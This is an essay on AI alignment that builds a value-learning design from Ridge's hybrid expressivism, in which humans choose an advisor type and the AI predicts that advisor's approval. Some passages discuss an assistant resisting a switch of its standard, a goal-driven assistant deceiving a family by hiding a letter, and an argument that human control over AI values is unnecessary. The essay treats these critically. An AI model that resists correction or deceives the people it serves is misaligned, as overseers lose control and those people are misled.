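# Predicted advisor approval and chosen advisor standards: a two-part design for AI values

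## What a moral judgment contains, and how AI systems learn from human approval

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what people mean by moral claims, whether those claims can be true, and what state of mind a person is in when she makes one. In papers from 2006 and 2007, the philosopher Michael Ridge proposed that a moral judgment combines approval of a type of ideal advisor with a factual belief about what such an advisor would approve. An ideal advisor is an imagined judge with better information, reasoning or temperament than ordinary people have. The same division could be used to give values to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The system would estimate what a specified advisor would approve, and humans would choose the advisor and take responsibility for the choice. Developers already train AI systems on human approval, but that approval comes from ordinary raters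 rather than an ideal advisor.

Ridge was joining an old dispute. Suppose Ida says "Exploiting miners is wrong", an example from Toppinen's *Hybrid Accounts of Ethical Thought and Talk*. Cognitivists hold that she states a belief, which is true if exploiting miners has the feature she attributes to it. Expressivists hold that she expresses an attitude, something closer to disapproval or a plan, without reporting that she has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* compares this to booing. A person who boos shows her dislike, while a person who says "I dislike this" makes a true or false statement about herself.

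Moral judgments seem to have features of both motivations and beliefs. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Higher-Order Expressivism*, imagines a voter called Gertrude who insists that she has a moral duty to vote for a certain party but votes for a different one. She explains that she never changed her mind, took no bribe and did not do it by accident. Most listeners would doubt that Gertrude believes in the duty at all, as we would expect if moral judgments were partly made of motivation. Yet people also call moral claims true or false and reason from them, as they do with beliefs. Pure expressivists, who hold that moral judgments consist only of attitudes, have particular trouble explaining moral words inside longer sentences, such as "If exploiting miners is wrong, the pastor will be mad." Ridge added beliefs to his account mainly because of this problem.

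Theories that say a moral judgment contains both a belief and an attitude are called hybrid theories. Hybrid cognitivists think the belief determines what a moral sentence means and the attitude is an addition, much as an ethnic slur refers to a group and also conveys contempt for it. Hybrid expressivists treat the attitude as primary. Ridge is a hybrid expressivist, and his reasons for using that label also matter for the AI design.

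### Ridge's account, with one sentence

Ridge introduced his view, "ecumenical expressivism", through a simplified version without an advisor. Schroeder (2007) quotes the key passage in *Finagling Frege*. In this version, a speaker who says "There is moral reason not to eat meat" expresses both a favourable attitude towards actions insofar as they have a certain property and "the belief that refraining from eating ...". The property is whichever one actually guides the speaker's approval of actions in general.

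Ridge preferred a version that replaces the bare property with an advisor. Schroeder (2009), in *Hybrid Expressivism*, calls this figure an "ideal observer", a name from an older family of theories. "Advisor" fits better because the figure matters for what it would recommend, and Toppinen also summarizes the view in terms of advice.

On this account, when Ida says that exploiting miners is wrong, she expresses an approval and a belief together. She approves of a certain advisor type, for example, someone who knows how the mine operates, thinks patiently, and has no money in it. She also believes that an advisor of this type would disapprove of exploiting miners. Ida brings the same approval to every moral question, so if she next considers whether it is wrong to lie to the pastor, she needs only a new belief about what the same advisor would think of the lie.

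It helps to name the two kinds of approval separately. Endorsement is Ida's approval of an advisor type as the one to follow, and advisor approval is the rating that the advisor would give an act.

Ridge holds that each speaker expresses the same endorsement with every moral sentence, so anyone who accepts the premises of a moral argument already has the attitude that its conclusion requires. Schroeder points out that without this constancy, a person could accept all the premises and still lack that attitude. The constancy is also convenient for an AI design, because humans would choose an advisor type once, or seldom, and the system would apply it to whatever question came up.

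Dividing the judgment this way may also help explain uncertainty. A person can be sure that a small kindness is mildly good but only half convinced that a large donation is very good. An attitude has only one strength, but we need to explain both how good the person thinks something is and how sure they are of it. Hybrid expressivists can try explaining the sureness as confidence in the belief, so that Ida's confidence is about what the advisor would approve. Toppinen says it is by no means clear that this will work. It does seem to miss Ida's doubt about whether she has picked the right advisor, because that is not a doubt about what the advisor would approve.

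### The belief depends on the endorsement

A second speaker, Elis, also says "Exploiting miners is wrong". In Toppinen's example, Elis disapproves of whatever fails to maximise happiness. In terms of advisors, he endorses one who recommends the act that produces the most happiness, and he believes this advisor would disapprove of exploiting miners. Ida and Elis therefore use the same sentence to express different beliefs. Hers is about how a patient and disinterested person who knows the mine would react, while his is about total happiness. If the mine's cheap coal made so many people better off that exploitation raised total happiness, Elis's belief would be false, but Ida's might still be true.

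The subject of the belief therefore depends on which advisor the speaker endorses, and can change over time for the same person. If Ida came to endorse Elis's advisor, her old sentence would then express a belief about happiness.

Other hybrid theorists also let the belief vary between speakers, so the variation alone does not make Ridge an expressivist. Schroeder identifies the difference by comparing Ridge's theory with a similar one from the philosopher Stephen Barker, using the sentence "That knife is good". On both theories, someone who approves of serrated knives expresses that approval and the belief that the knife is serrated, while someone who approves of blunt knives expresses that approval and the belief that it is blunt. But on Barker's theory the sentence would describe the knife in the same way even if speakers expressed no attitude with it. On Ridge's theory the belief gets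 its content from the attitude the speaker expresses, much as "it" gets its meaning from an earlier noun, so without the attitude there would be no particular belief. Schroeder thinks the comparison with pronouns cannot be literally right, because the sentence contains no earlier noun to refer back to. Still, he grants that the belief's dependence on the attitude entitles Ridge to call his view the heir of traditional expressivism.

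Schroeder also thinks the inheritance's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. One of his objections is about communication. If Ida expresses whichever attitude she has, a listener must already know which advisor she endorses in order to learn it from her words, and it becomes hard to say what "express" means. Toppinen raises a problem about disagreement. Suppose Elis decides that exploiting miners is not wrong after all. He and Ida plainly disagree. Yet one person could consistently endorse both advisors, believe that Ida's would condemn exploiting miners, and believe that Elis's would not. The two judgments therefore don't conflict, at least as the early account describes them. To solve this, Toppinen proposes that the sentence expresses the more abstract state of having an attitude and a belief that fit together in the right way, whatever their particular content.

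These are objections to Ridge's theory of what moral words such as "wrong" mean. An AI system built on the same pattern can predict an advisor's ratings even if that theory is false. The communication problem seems to me not to arise at all, since developers can write down the advisor type.

The disagreement would remain even if Ida's system perfectly predicted her advisor and Elis's system perfectly predicted his. The two systems could still recommend opposite things, and no factual finding would show that either had made a mistake.

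Ridge himself moved on, and his 2014 book *Impassioned Belief* replaced advisors with standards of practical reasoning.

### What evidence can settle

Ida's belief is about a matter of fact, even though its subject is imaginary. A patient, disinterested person who knew the mine either would or would not disapprove of how it treats the miners. Ida could look for evidence by finding people who come close to this description, showing them the wage records and accident reports, and asking them. The evidence would be indirect, because nobody can interview the ideal advisor, and a vague description may leave some questions without an answer. But she would know what kind of evidence counts for or against her belief. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist quoted by Bex-Priestley, made this point before Ridge. He wrote in 1936 that if two people already disapprove of a type of action, one can bring the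 other to condemn a particular act by showing that it belongs to the type, and that whether it does is "a plain question of fact".

Endorsement is different because it does not describe the world. Ida's endorsement of her patient advisor therefore cannot be inaccurate, though she may not know exactly which advisor she endorses. Other people can still criticise it, for example by showing her that advisors of this type recommend things she finds appalling, or that she endorses a different type when her own money is at stake. She might then change her mind, but these facts would persuade her only because of other things she cares about.

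A moral judgment can therefore contain a true belief and still be wrong. Bex-Priestley illustrates this with two characters. Luna approves of acting in accordance with God's will, and she believes that God wills people to give to charity. Jeffrey approves only of doing as one pleases without actively harming others. He doesn't want to give, and he believes that keeping his money doesn't actively harm anyone. Bex-Priestley takes Luna's factual belief to be false and Jeffrey's to be true, but still sides with Luna that there is moral reason to give to charity. This is also a moral judgment, made from a third standpoint. Similarly, an AI system could predict an advisor's approval perfectly even though nobody should have chosen that advisor.

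### How developers train on human ratings

Most current conversational AI systems are large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust these so that the model gets good at predicting the next fragment in an enormous collection of existing text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a rude or dishonest one, but it has no particular tendency to give the answer a user would want.

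To supply that tendency, developers collect human ratings. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give consistent marks out of ten. The person or process whose ratings train or guide a system is its overseer. Human overseers are slow and expensive, and training requires far more judgments than they can give. Developers therefore use the ratings they have to train another model, called the reward model, to predict how people would rate an output.

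A reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual method, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half that a rater chooses A. If A scores one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if A scores three points higher, about 95%. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the probability of the choices that the raters made.

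The developers then use the scores to train the language model. The model answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process, repeated many times, is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score when the model writes very differently from how it did before this stage, because the reward model learned only from the kinds of answers raters saw. It may give high scores to very different answers that people would dislike.

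As of late 2026, human ratings are one of several training signals. For mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on automatic checks, such as whether a proof passes a proof checker or a program passes its tests. They also have AI models grade answers against written principles or scoring guides, which is cheaper than hiring people. Some methods train the language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. Human judgment matters most where no automatic check exists, as with moral advice. Developers publish little about how much of each signal they use.

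A reward model estimates what a judge would approve, which is close to the factual half of Ridge's account. But the judge is an actual overseer, who may be in a hurry or fall for a confident wrong answer. Ordinary training also has no separate step in which anyone describes a type of advisor and endorses it. Developers make that choice piecemeal, when they decide whom to hire as raters, what instructions to give them and how to settle their disagreements. Written principles for an AI grader are closer to an explicit description of an advisor, because other people can read them and object.

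## Dividing the work between the system and the humans

The design assigns one half of Ridge's split to humans and the other to the system. Humans choose an advisor type, T, and describe it in words, for example "the user, fully informed, after a day's thought". In a situation x, which includes everything the system has learned about the case, the system lists the actions it could take. For each action a, it estimates q_T(x, a), the rating between 0 and 1 that an advisor of type T would give a in x. If it is unsure what the advisor would say, it averages the possible ratings, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. For example, if it thinks ratings of 0.6 and 1.0 are equally likely, its estimate is 0.8. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

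The humans supply the endorsement by choosing T, and the system's estimates stand in for the factual belief in Ridge's account. The humans have to choose T first, because until then there is no particular rating to estimate.

Writing T down also avoids a problem that Schroeder raises for Ridge, who allows that a speaker may have no clear idea of the standard that guides her approval. Schroeder compares this speaker to Lois Lane. Lois believes that Superman flies, and she might also believe that if Clark Kent flies, she is a walrus. She has no reason to conclude that she is a walrus, because she doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. Similarly, a speaker who can't tell whether two of her moral beliefs concern the same standard could rationally accept the premises of a moral argument and reject its conclusion. The design labels every estimate with T, so anyone can check that every step in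 a longer argument refers to the same advisor.

### A diagnosis and two advisors

Suppose a patient learns she has a serious illness and asks the AI assistant that handles her messages to keep the diagnosis from her adult daughter. The illness does not run in families, so the daughter's own health is not at stake. The assistant can tell the daughter, say nothing, or urge the patient to tell her.

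The humans are considering two types of advisor. One is the patient herself, fully informed about her illness and about how her daughter would take the news. The other is a panel of people who know the same facts and have no stake in the family.

| Action | Patient, fully informed | Impartial, informed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Say nothing | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Urge the patient to tell her | 0.70 | 0.80 |

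The assistant says nothing if T is the patient, but urges her to tell her daughter if T is the panel. The facts are the same in both columns, and the assistant may have predicted both sets of ratings perfectly, so the choice of advisor alone changes the action. More medical evidence would not remove the difference, because both advisors already have it.

The choice of T doesn't always matter, though. Both advisors put telling the daughter last, so if urging were impossible, the assistant would stay silent under either. The table also covers only the options the system generated. Asking the patient why she wants secrecy might have scored higher than any of them.

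The humans could take a weighted average of the two advisors' ratings. If the patient's ratings get weight w and the panel's get 1 − w, then silence scores 0.85w + 0.50(1 − w) and urging scores 0.70w + 0.80(1 − w). Silence scores higher when w is more than two thirds. But somebody has to pick w, which amounts to endorsing a composite advisor. The sum also assumes that 0.85 from the patient represents as much approval as 0.85 from the panel, which may not be true.

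### The nearest existing proposals

No published AI design appears to start from Ridge's theory, but some proposals arrive at similar designs. The closest is *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital. It describes an agent that scores each possible action by how good its human operator would judge it "upon reflection", and takes the one with the highest score. That score is q_T with T set to "the operator, upon reflection". The essay leaves both "the operator" and "upon reflection" to be defined, and treats defining them as research problems. In the two-part design, the definitions are also choices that the humans could make differently and are responsible for. Coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also relies on an idealised judge. It would have an AI system work out what people would want if they knew more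 and thought longer.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a person's later self as the judge. One of its constraints on AI systems, "reflective endorsement", measures how far a person, looking back from her final state of preferences, would still support the way things went. In this report's terms, that is advisor approval with the later self as advisor. The result depends on when one asks, a point made in the paper. The later self may also be partly shaped by the assistant. If the assistant spent a month talking the patient into secrecy, she might fully support its silence in retrospect, and this constraint alone would not catch the problem. An advisor type whose description excludes the assistant's influence would at least aim at a judgment the assistant had not shaped.

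*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes closest to a working version of this design. A language model leads each user through a dialogue that prompts her to reflect, and developers use the values she arrives at to align the system. The advisor is in effect the user as she is after the conversation. Because she actually reflects, the system can learn from her real answers. The drawbacks are that she never chooses among advisor types and that the language model may steer her during the conversation.

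The training of prediction algorithms also offers a precedent for this division of work. Suppose a hospital thinks a missed tumour is much worse than a false alarm. It can build this preference into training by penalising misses more heavily. Or it can train a model to give accurate probabilities and then choose a low threshold for ordering a scan. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues for the second method, which can do better even when the score for success includes the hospital's preference. One reason is that practical training almost always combines the weighted penalties with controls on the model's complexity.

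The parallel is imperfect because the hospital can learn the probability of a tumour before deciding what it cares about, whereas q_T does not exist as a target until someone picks T. Developers could get closer to the hospital's second method by training one model on many kinds of judges and including a description of the judge in the input. The humans could then choose or change T after training.

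### Present approval and fixed goals

An ordinary reward model also predicts approval, but from raters as they are. Formally, this is the same design with T set to "whoever is rating today, in the time available", though few people would choose that advisor. On the day of her diagnosis, the patient may be frightened and might want the assistant to lie if her daughter asked it a direct question. A month later, knowing more, she might be glad it hadn't lied.

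*It Matters How You Say It* (2026), which compared several styles an AI advisor could use to help people evaluate information, gives some evidence of this kind of gap. Participants most liked a style they described as "concise and easy to use", but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. A style that raised accuracy and prompted the deepest reflection ranked third in their preferences. The study was about judging information, not moral advice, and liking a style is different from approving an action. Still, a system that aimed at what these participants preferred would have helped them less than one that used the third-ranked style.

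Relying on present approval also makes it unclear whose approval counts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026) found that people's open-ended answers gave conflicting definitions even of truthfulness, a widely shared value, and openly disagreed about how human-like a model should be. Training on pooled ratings lets the majority's preferences absorb the minority's, and the resulting advisor is a blend that nobody described or endorsed. An explicit T can still be a blend, but someone has to propose it.

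Developers could instead give a system a fixed goal and let it look for actions that achieve it. If the assistant's goal were to keep the family's distress low, it might hide a hospital letter from the daughter or invent a reason for her mother's tiredness. In the two-part design, each of these acts would need the advisor's highest rating, and neither the informed patient nor the panel seems likely to give it. The developers would not have to anticipate these acts.

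The contrast is less sharp than it may look, because a system that always takes the action with the highest q_T is also maximising something. According to Arbital's essay, an approval-directed agent, which takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest, will shut down on request because the user would approve. This is plausible when the advisor is the person making the request, but much less certain when the advisor is idealised. Suppose a hospital wants to switch the assistant from the patient's standard to the panel's. The fully informed patient might rate refusing the switch above accepting it, and the assistant would then resist the switch, much as another system might resist a change to its goal. The humans can avoid this by keeping the choice of T outside the set of actions that the system rates, or by choosing an advisor who would accept replacement.

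### The argument for the design

The case for dividing the work this way has four premises:

1. What an advisor of type T would approve is a question of fact.
2. Developers can train and test systems on questions of fact.
3. Approval settles which T to follow.
4. Humans should be the ones to give that approval.

If all four hold, the system should estimate advisor approval and humans should choose the advisor.

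Premise 1 holds only if the description of T contains no moral terms. If T is "a wise and decent person", the system has to answer a moral question, who counts as decent, before it can predict anything. "Impartial" can raise the same problem. Membership in an impartial panel is a matter of fact if "impartial" means having no stake in the family. But if it means giving each person's interests the weight they deserve, identifying the members requires a moral judgment in the half of the work that was supposed to be factual. A purely factual description may also fail to determine a verdict in some cases.

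Premise 2 is false as it stands. How many people sneezed in Rome on a given day in the year 100 is a question of fact, but no one can train a system to answer it. The premise should cover only facts for which developers can get evidence. They can get it when the advisor is close to real people. For example, they could find patients who once asked for secrecy and who now know how their illness went, ask them to rate what their assistants did, and check the system's predictions against ratings left out of its training data. This check becomes less useful the further T is from anyone who exists, and nobody can sample the approval of "the patient, after a thousand years' thought."

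*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written prompts. Two choices were enough to match the predictive value of a prompt. This is encouraging for premise 2, since choices are easy to collect, but less so for the step in which humans describe an advisor in words. They should probably test a written T on sample cases before relying on it.

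Premise 3 can be read as a claim about psychology or about correctness. The psychological claim is Ridge's view that the advisor Ida endorses determines what her moral beliefs are about. Read as a claim about correctness, the premise says that approving of an advisor makes it the right one to follow, which expressivists need not accept. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge 2015) discusses how some expressivists, known as quasi-realists, try to make sense of ordinary remarks such as "I believe this is wrong, but I might be mistaken". On the standard account, from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, the speaker is worrying that some improvement in herself would lead her to give up the belief.

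This account fits the design well. Humans can endorse the patient as T and still worry that they would have chosen the panel if they had watched more families go through this. Ridge notes that it is less clear whether the account covers mistakes so fundamental that no improvement would reveal them. The argument can leave that question open because it needs only the weaker claim that no measurement of the system's predictions can show which T to follow, which the diagnosis table establishes.

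### Why humans should give the approval

The weak step is from premise 3 to premise 4. Ridge's theory describes what a moral judgment consists of within one mind. Ida supplies both the endorsement and the belief, and the theory doesn't imply that the two could come from different parties, or who should supply each.

The gap is wider in the later version of his view. In *Expressivism and Collectives*, Ridge (2018) describes the attitude in a moral judgment as a "normative perspective", a set of stable, high-level intentions to reject certain standards of practical reasoning and to deliberate and act only as the remaining standards allow. Such a perspective always concerns how its holder will act, but in the design the humans endorse the standards and the system acts.

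The same paper contains part of an answer, because it is mainly about judging agents very unlike oneself. The expressivist Allan Gibbard held that judging what someone else ought to do is planning what to do if one were in exactly their circumstances. Ridge objects that a person who thinks the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq has no plans for being a nation-state. On his account, she needs only her perspective and a belief that the standards she has not rejected would have required the country to stay out. Being an AI assistant that answers thousands of patients at once is about as hard to imagine as being a nation-state, but the patient can judge in the same way that the assistant ought to keep quiet.

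But she needs the belief in order to do this. If the assistant reports that her fully informed self would rate silence highest, and she accepts the report, she holds both the belief and the endorsement, which together make an ordinary moral judgment. If the assistant just stays silent, the endorsement is hers but the estimate is in the system, and nobody has judged that silence was right in this case. The same would be true of nearly everything a busy assistant does. This objection isn't decisive, since a client who tells her lawyer to protect her interests has not judged every letter the lawyer sends. But the humans are then responsible for a standard, and only indirectly for its results.

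Premise 4 is therefore a moral judgment about how power over these choices ought to be shared, and it needs its own defence. Saying that humans are good at choosing standards would be a poor defence, because Ellis and Huang's participants often chose the less accurate of the two ways of conveying their preferences. There is little reason to expect people to do better with something as abstract as an advisor type.

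A better defence is that people discover the two kinds of mistake in different ways. Developers can find a bad estimate by comparing it with the ratings people actually give. That comparison can't reveal a bad endorsement, which people discover when they live with the results and find that they object, as the daughter might on learning that the assistant had known for months. The people who will find out what T leads to should therefore be able to choose it and to change that choice. If the system supplied both the estimates and the endorsement, a single training fault could distort both, and those who noticed the harm would have no separate part to replace.

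Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that the ethics of present AI systems is an extension of the ethics of the people who design them. If that is right, a developer who lets the system pick its own advisor is still making the choice, but indirectly, through training data and ratings, where other people will find it hard to inspect. In that case, Premise 4 just requires humans to make the choice openly.

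Lu does not think this must last. The paper sets out conditions under which an AI system would have an ethics of its own, including the ability to revise its moral framework when it finds inconsistencies. The defence from origins would weaken for a system that met those conditions, but the defence from mistakes would hold as long as people had better means of correcting themselves than of correcting the system. Neither argument would justify keeping the choice with humans forever, and neither settles which humans should have it. The patient, the daughter, the hospital and the developer could each appeal to the arguments so far.

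### Whether the design needs expressivism

Premise 3 relies on expressivism, and moral realists would reject it because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone approves of. A realist could still run the same system by treating the advisor as evidence of moral truth, as a court treats an expert witness. Choosing T then means asking whose judgments are most likely to be right, a question that realists think has an answer independent of anyone's endorsement.

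On this view, if there is one best action in the diagnosis table, at least one of the two advisors has ranked the options wrongly. The realist would look for sources of error, such as the patient's fear or the panel's distance from the family, and would become more confident if several independent panels agreed. An expressivist would learn from that agreement what the panels think, but would give it no further weight unless she already endorsed advisors of that kind or found that she did when she saw their verdicts.

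In practice, the realist and the expressivist may behave much alike. The realist has no list of moral truths to check an advisor against, so she has to test it on cases she already feels sure about, and the expressivist would do the same. They differ about what could still be wrong afterwards. For a realist, T might still be a bad guide even if everyone would endorse it after unlimited reflection. Ridge thought the standard expressivist account might not cover this kind of fundamental mistake.

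Hybrid cognitivists also find a belief and an attitude in moral judgment, but they would interpret the system's output in yet another way. Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, separate them from hybrid expressivists by a principle called Inheritance. Hybrid cognitivists accept this principle, which holds that a moral judgment is true exactly when the belief it contains is true. If they took that belief to be about an advisor's approval, a system that predicted the approval perfectly would have the moral facts right, and choosing T would be a question about what "wrong" means.

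Hybrid expressivists deny Inheritance, for the reason Luna and Jeffrey illustrated. This means that a more accurate system in this design can act worse. Bex-Priestley and Gamester describe Connie, who disapproves of whatever fails to maximise utility and mistakenly believes that lying fails to maximise it. Suppose lying is in fact wrong, but for a reason unrelated to utility. A system that followed Connie's standard with perfect accuracy would lie, while one that made her mistake would rightly refrain.

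Some realists would go further and drop premise 4. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral values are objective, and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow those values whatever its designers want. The paper compares this to mathematics, where an AI, a human and an extraterrestrial who follow a correct proof all reach the same result. On this view, human control over T might only get in the way.

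The comparison with proof doesn't fully support the argument. A proof gets everyone to the same belief, but an agent could know that keeping the secret was wrong and keep it anyway, as people do. The argument therefore assumes that a "genuine moral agent" would act on what it knew. A realist who accepts the whole argument would still need a way to tell such an agent from a system that had only learned to talk like one, and the obvious way is to compare its verdicts with those of advisors people already trust.

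## Defining the advisor whose approval is predicted

Many different people would fit the description "the patient, fully informed". One is the patient on the evening of her diagnosis, just after reading her own scan results. Another is the patient a year later, who has met other families with the same illness and no longer minds who knows about hers. They may rate the secret very differently, so a usable description of the advisor type T has to settle at least six things:

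- whose values the advisor starts with, such as the patient's when she asked for secrecy or the ones she held before she fell ill
- what she learns, which could be only her prognosis or also what it would be like to live through each outcome
- how long she thinks
- the order in which she learns things
- the conditions she thinks under, including whether she is in pain, whom she talks to and whether the assistant helps her
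- whether she reports what she wants for herself or what she wants for the patient as she is now.

Philosophers faced most of these questions when they tried to explain what makes things right or good, so their objections to one another's theories are useful to anyone writing a description of the advisor.

### From an all-knowing observer to an informed self

Roderick Firth gave ideal observer theory its best-known form in 1952. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes his definition, on which a moral claim about an act means that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer perceives everything and knows every fact except the ethical ones. This exception keeps the definition from being circular. Firth wrote that any plausible description of this observer would be "a partial description of God".

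Firth's definition is about how any observer who fits his description would react, so it yields no verdict if two such observers react differently. In the same way, q_T is a single number only if everyone who fits the description of T would give about the same rating.

Ben-Moshe objects that Firth's observer is so far removed from human sensibilities that it is unclear how anyone could find out its reactions or why they should bind us. The difficulty of finding out its reactions is serious for an AI developer, who would have no examples of such an observer to train on.

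Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, moved the judge much closer to real people. He imagines an actual person, A, with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and no faults in her reasoning about how to get what she wants, and calls this improved person A+. Roughly, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus does know, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

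Railton asks what A+ wants for A because A+ may want different things for herself. For example, A+ already knows everything, so she does not need more information. The informed patient would see no point in going to her next hospital appointment because she knows what the doctor will say, but she would want the actual patient to go. An assistant that followed the informed patient's wishes for herself would cancel the appointment.

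Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that the informed self has to adjust her own tastes to suit the actual person, but Railton gives her no standard for doing it. Suppose she has tried many wines and now loves an expensive one. She knows that her actual self, with an untrained palate, wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price, so she doesn't recommend it. But to reason this way she needs a prior idea of what is good for her actual self, which is what Railton's account is meant to explain. Requiring her to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone.

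The circularity matters less for an AI design, because a developer isn't trying to explain what "good" means. But "benevolent" is still a moral word, which the description of T has to avoid. Shemmer suggests a more usable condition, that the advisor should give only advice she could justify to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. His example is an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. She would like her actual self to convert too, but she may have no justification that an unconverted friend could accept. Developers could apply a version of this condition by asking raters for their reasons and showing those reasons to people the patient trusts.

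The description must also specify the question the advisor answers. Railton was explaining what is good for a person, which he distinguishes from what is morally right, and he accepts that some people's interests may include things others find wrong or repulsive. The informed patient might say that silence is best for her because it spares her some painful conversations. If asked what the assistant ought to do, taking her daughter into account, she might rate urging higher.

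Railton also offers some help with prediction. The milk is bad for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and Lonnie-Plus only recognises them, so a system could look at those facts directly without simulating an all-knowing Lonnie. Railton suggests that a good enough theory of how desires vary with beliefs would let us drop the imaginary A+. Nobody has such a theory, but a model trained on many people's ratings before and after they learned something new would be a rough substitute.

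### The reason for improving the advisor

The philosopher David Enoch asks why someone who thinks approval makes things good should want to improve the approver. We charge a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Likewise, he argues, improving a person's desires makes sense only if there is an independent truth for them to track.

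Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the improvements give a person a more accurate idea of what her options would be like. He compares this with finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each and vary the order. These steps give her better information about each flavour, and the tester can take them without believing in a right answer independent of what she likes.

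Sobel's reply suggests that each condition in T should improve the patient's picture of her options without changing what she cares about. "Having read what happened to similar families" passes this test. "Less attached to her privacy" fails because it changes what she cares about, and a developer who added it would be steering her towards a verdict. Some conditions are hard to classify. Relief from pain would help her take in information, but it might also change what she wants.

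### What one advisor can know

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that identifying a person's well-being with what she would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. Connie Rosati published a related criticism in 1995. Both doubted that a single mind could hold all the information.

Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains her argument by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of how to live. Choosing peach over liquorice doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone who decides whether to spend her life attending closely to other people's feelings or in "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be the right sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own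 left to prefer either.

Sobel considered several ways for the advisor to gather the experience she needs, and Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* lays them out as a series of cases. If she does not live a life, she may miss something that only living it would reveal. If she lives many lives in a row, each one affects how she experiences the next. She could instead forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end, but she would then judge every life from a viewpoint she did not have while living it, and might misjudge how it felt.

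Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments count only against advisors who know everything about their options, and that Rosati might accept one who knows everything she is capable of knowing. Gwern rejects the assumption that the advisor must never err, because a standard that strict would rule out nearly any moral system, since any of them can leave some questions unsettled. Among the later replies Gwern collects, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs with a points system and accepts that the ranking will be imprecise. Anton Tupa argues that an advisor can judge a life from facts about it without adopting its point of view.

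These replies seem strong enough for an AI system, which usually has to compare a few actions rather than every life a person could lead. A developer can replace "fully informed" with a list of what the advisor has learned. The patient might read her medical notes and hear from twenty parents who told their children about an illness and twenty who kept it secret. But if she has never been close to her daughter, hearing about other people's closeness may not tell her what it would be like. The developer could add a week spent with one of these families to the list, but would then have to predict how that week would affect her.

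Don Loeb, who largely agrees with Sobel, objects that it would take lifetimes to learn enough. Limiting the advisor to the science of her own day doesn't satisfy him, because what is good for a person would then depend on when she lived. That is a problem for a theory of the good, but developers can accept it if they date the information in T and update it as medicine changes.

### The order in which the advisor learns

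A new fact can affect someone differently depending on what she has already heard. Railton hoped to get from a real person to A+ through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on her desires. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he called a big "if".

Suppose the patient hears forty accounts from other families, and that her ratings depend on which ones come first.

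| | Say nothing | Urge the patient to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of secrecy first | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Accounts of telling first | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.72 |

If T includes a fixed order, the developer who picks the order also picks the verdict. T could instead be an average over n possible orders,

q_T(x, a) = (1/n) × [q_1(x, a) + … + q_n(x, a)],

where q_i is the rating that the advisor would give after hearing the accounts in order i. The average favours silence by 0.02, which is much less than the effect of changing the order. A more cautious rule would follow the advisor only when the same action wins in every order, and otherwise have the assistant ask the patient again.

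All of these rules are workable, but they describe different advisors. Developers can find out how much the choice between them matters by giving real people the same material in random order and measuring how much their ratings vary.

### How far the advisor may change

An advisor may also learn so much that the actual person no longer recognises herself in the advice. Shemmer describes a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving difficult theorems. That self's wish to work on a theorem has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life good.

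Rosati's version of the objection is that a person's good must connect with something she cares about. In Norlin's example, a tactless woman embarrasses her friends by openly pointing out their faults. Her advisor must empathise with the friends to understand how this feels. The woman lacks that empathy, so she may not care that the advisor wants her to stop. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want her to.

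Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the advisor against Rosati by counting personal ideals as part of what motivates a person. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, a kinder advisor isn't foreign to her. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself allows that an informed self can have authority over us if that self addresses the concerns that made us want a better viewpoint.

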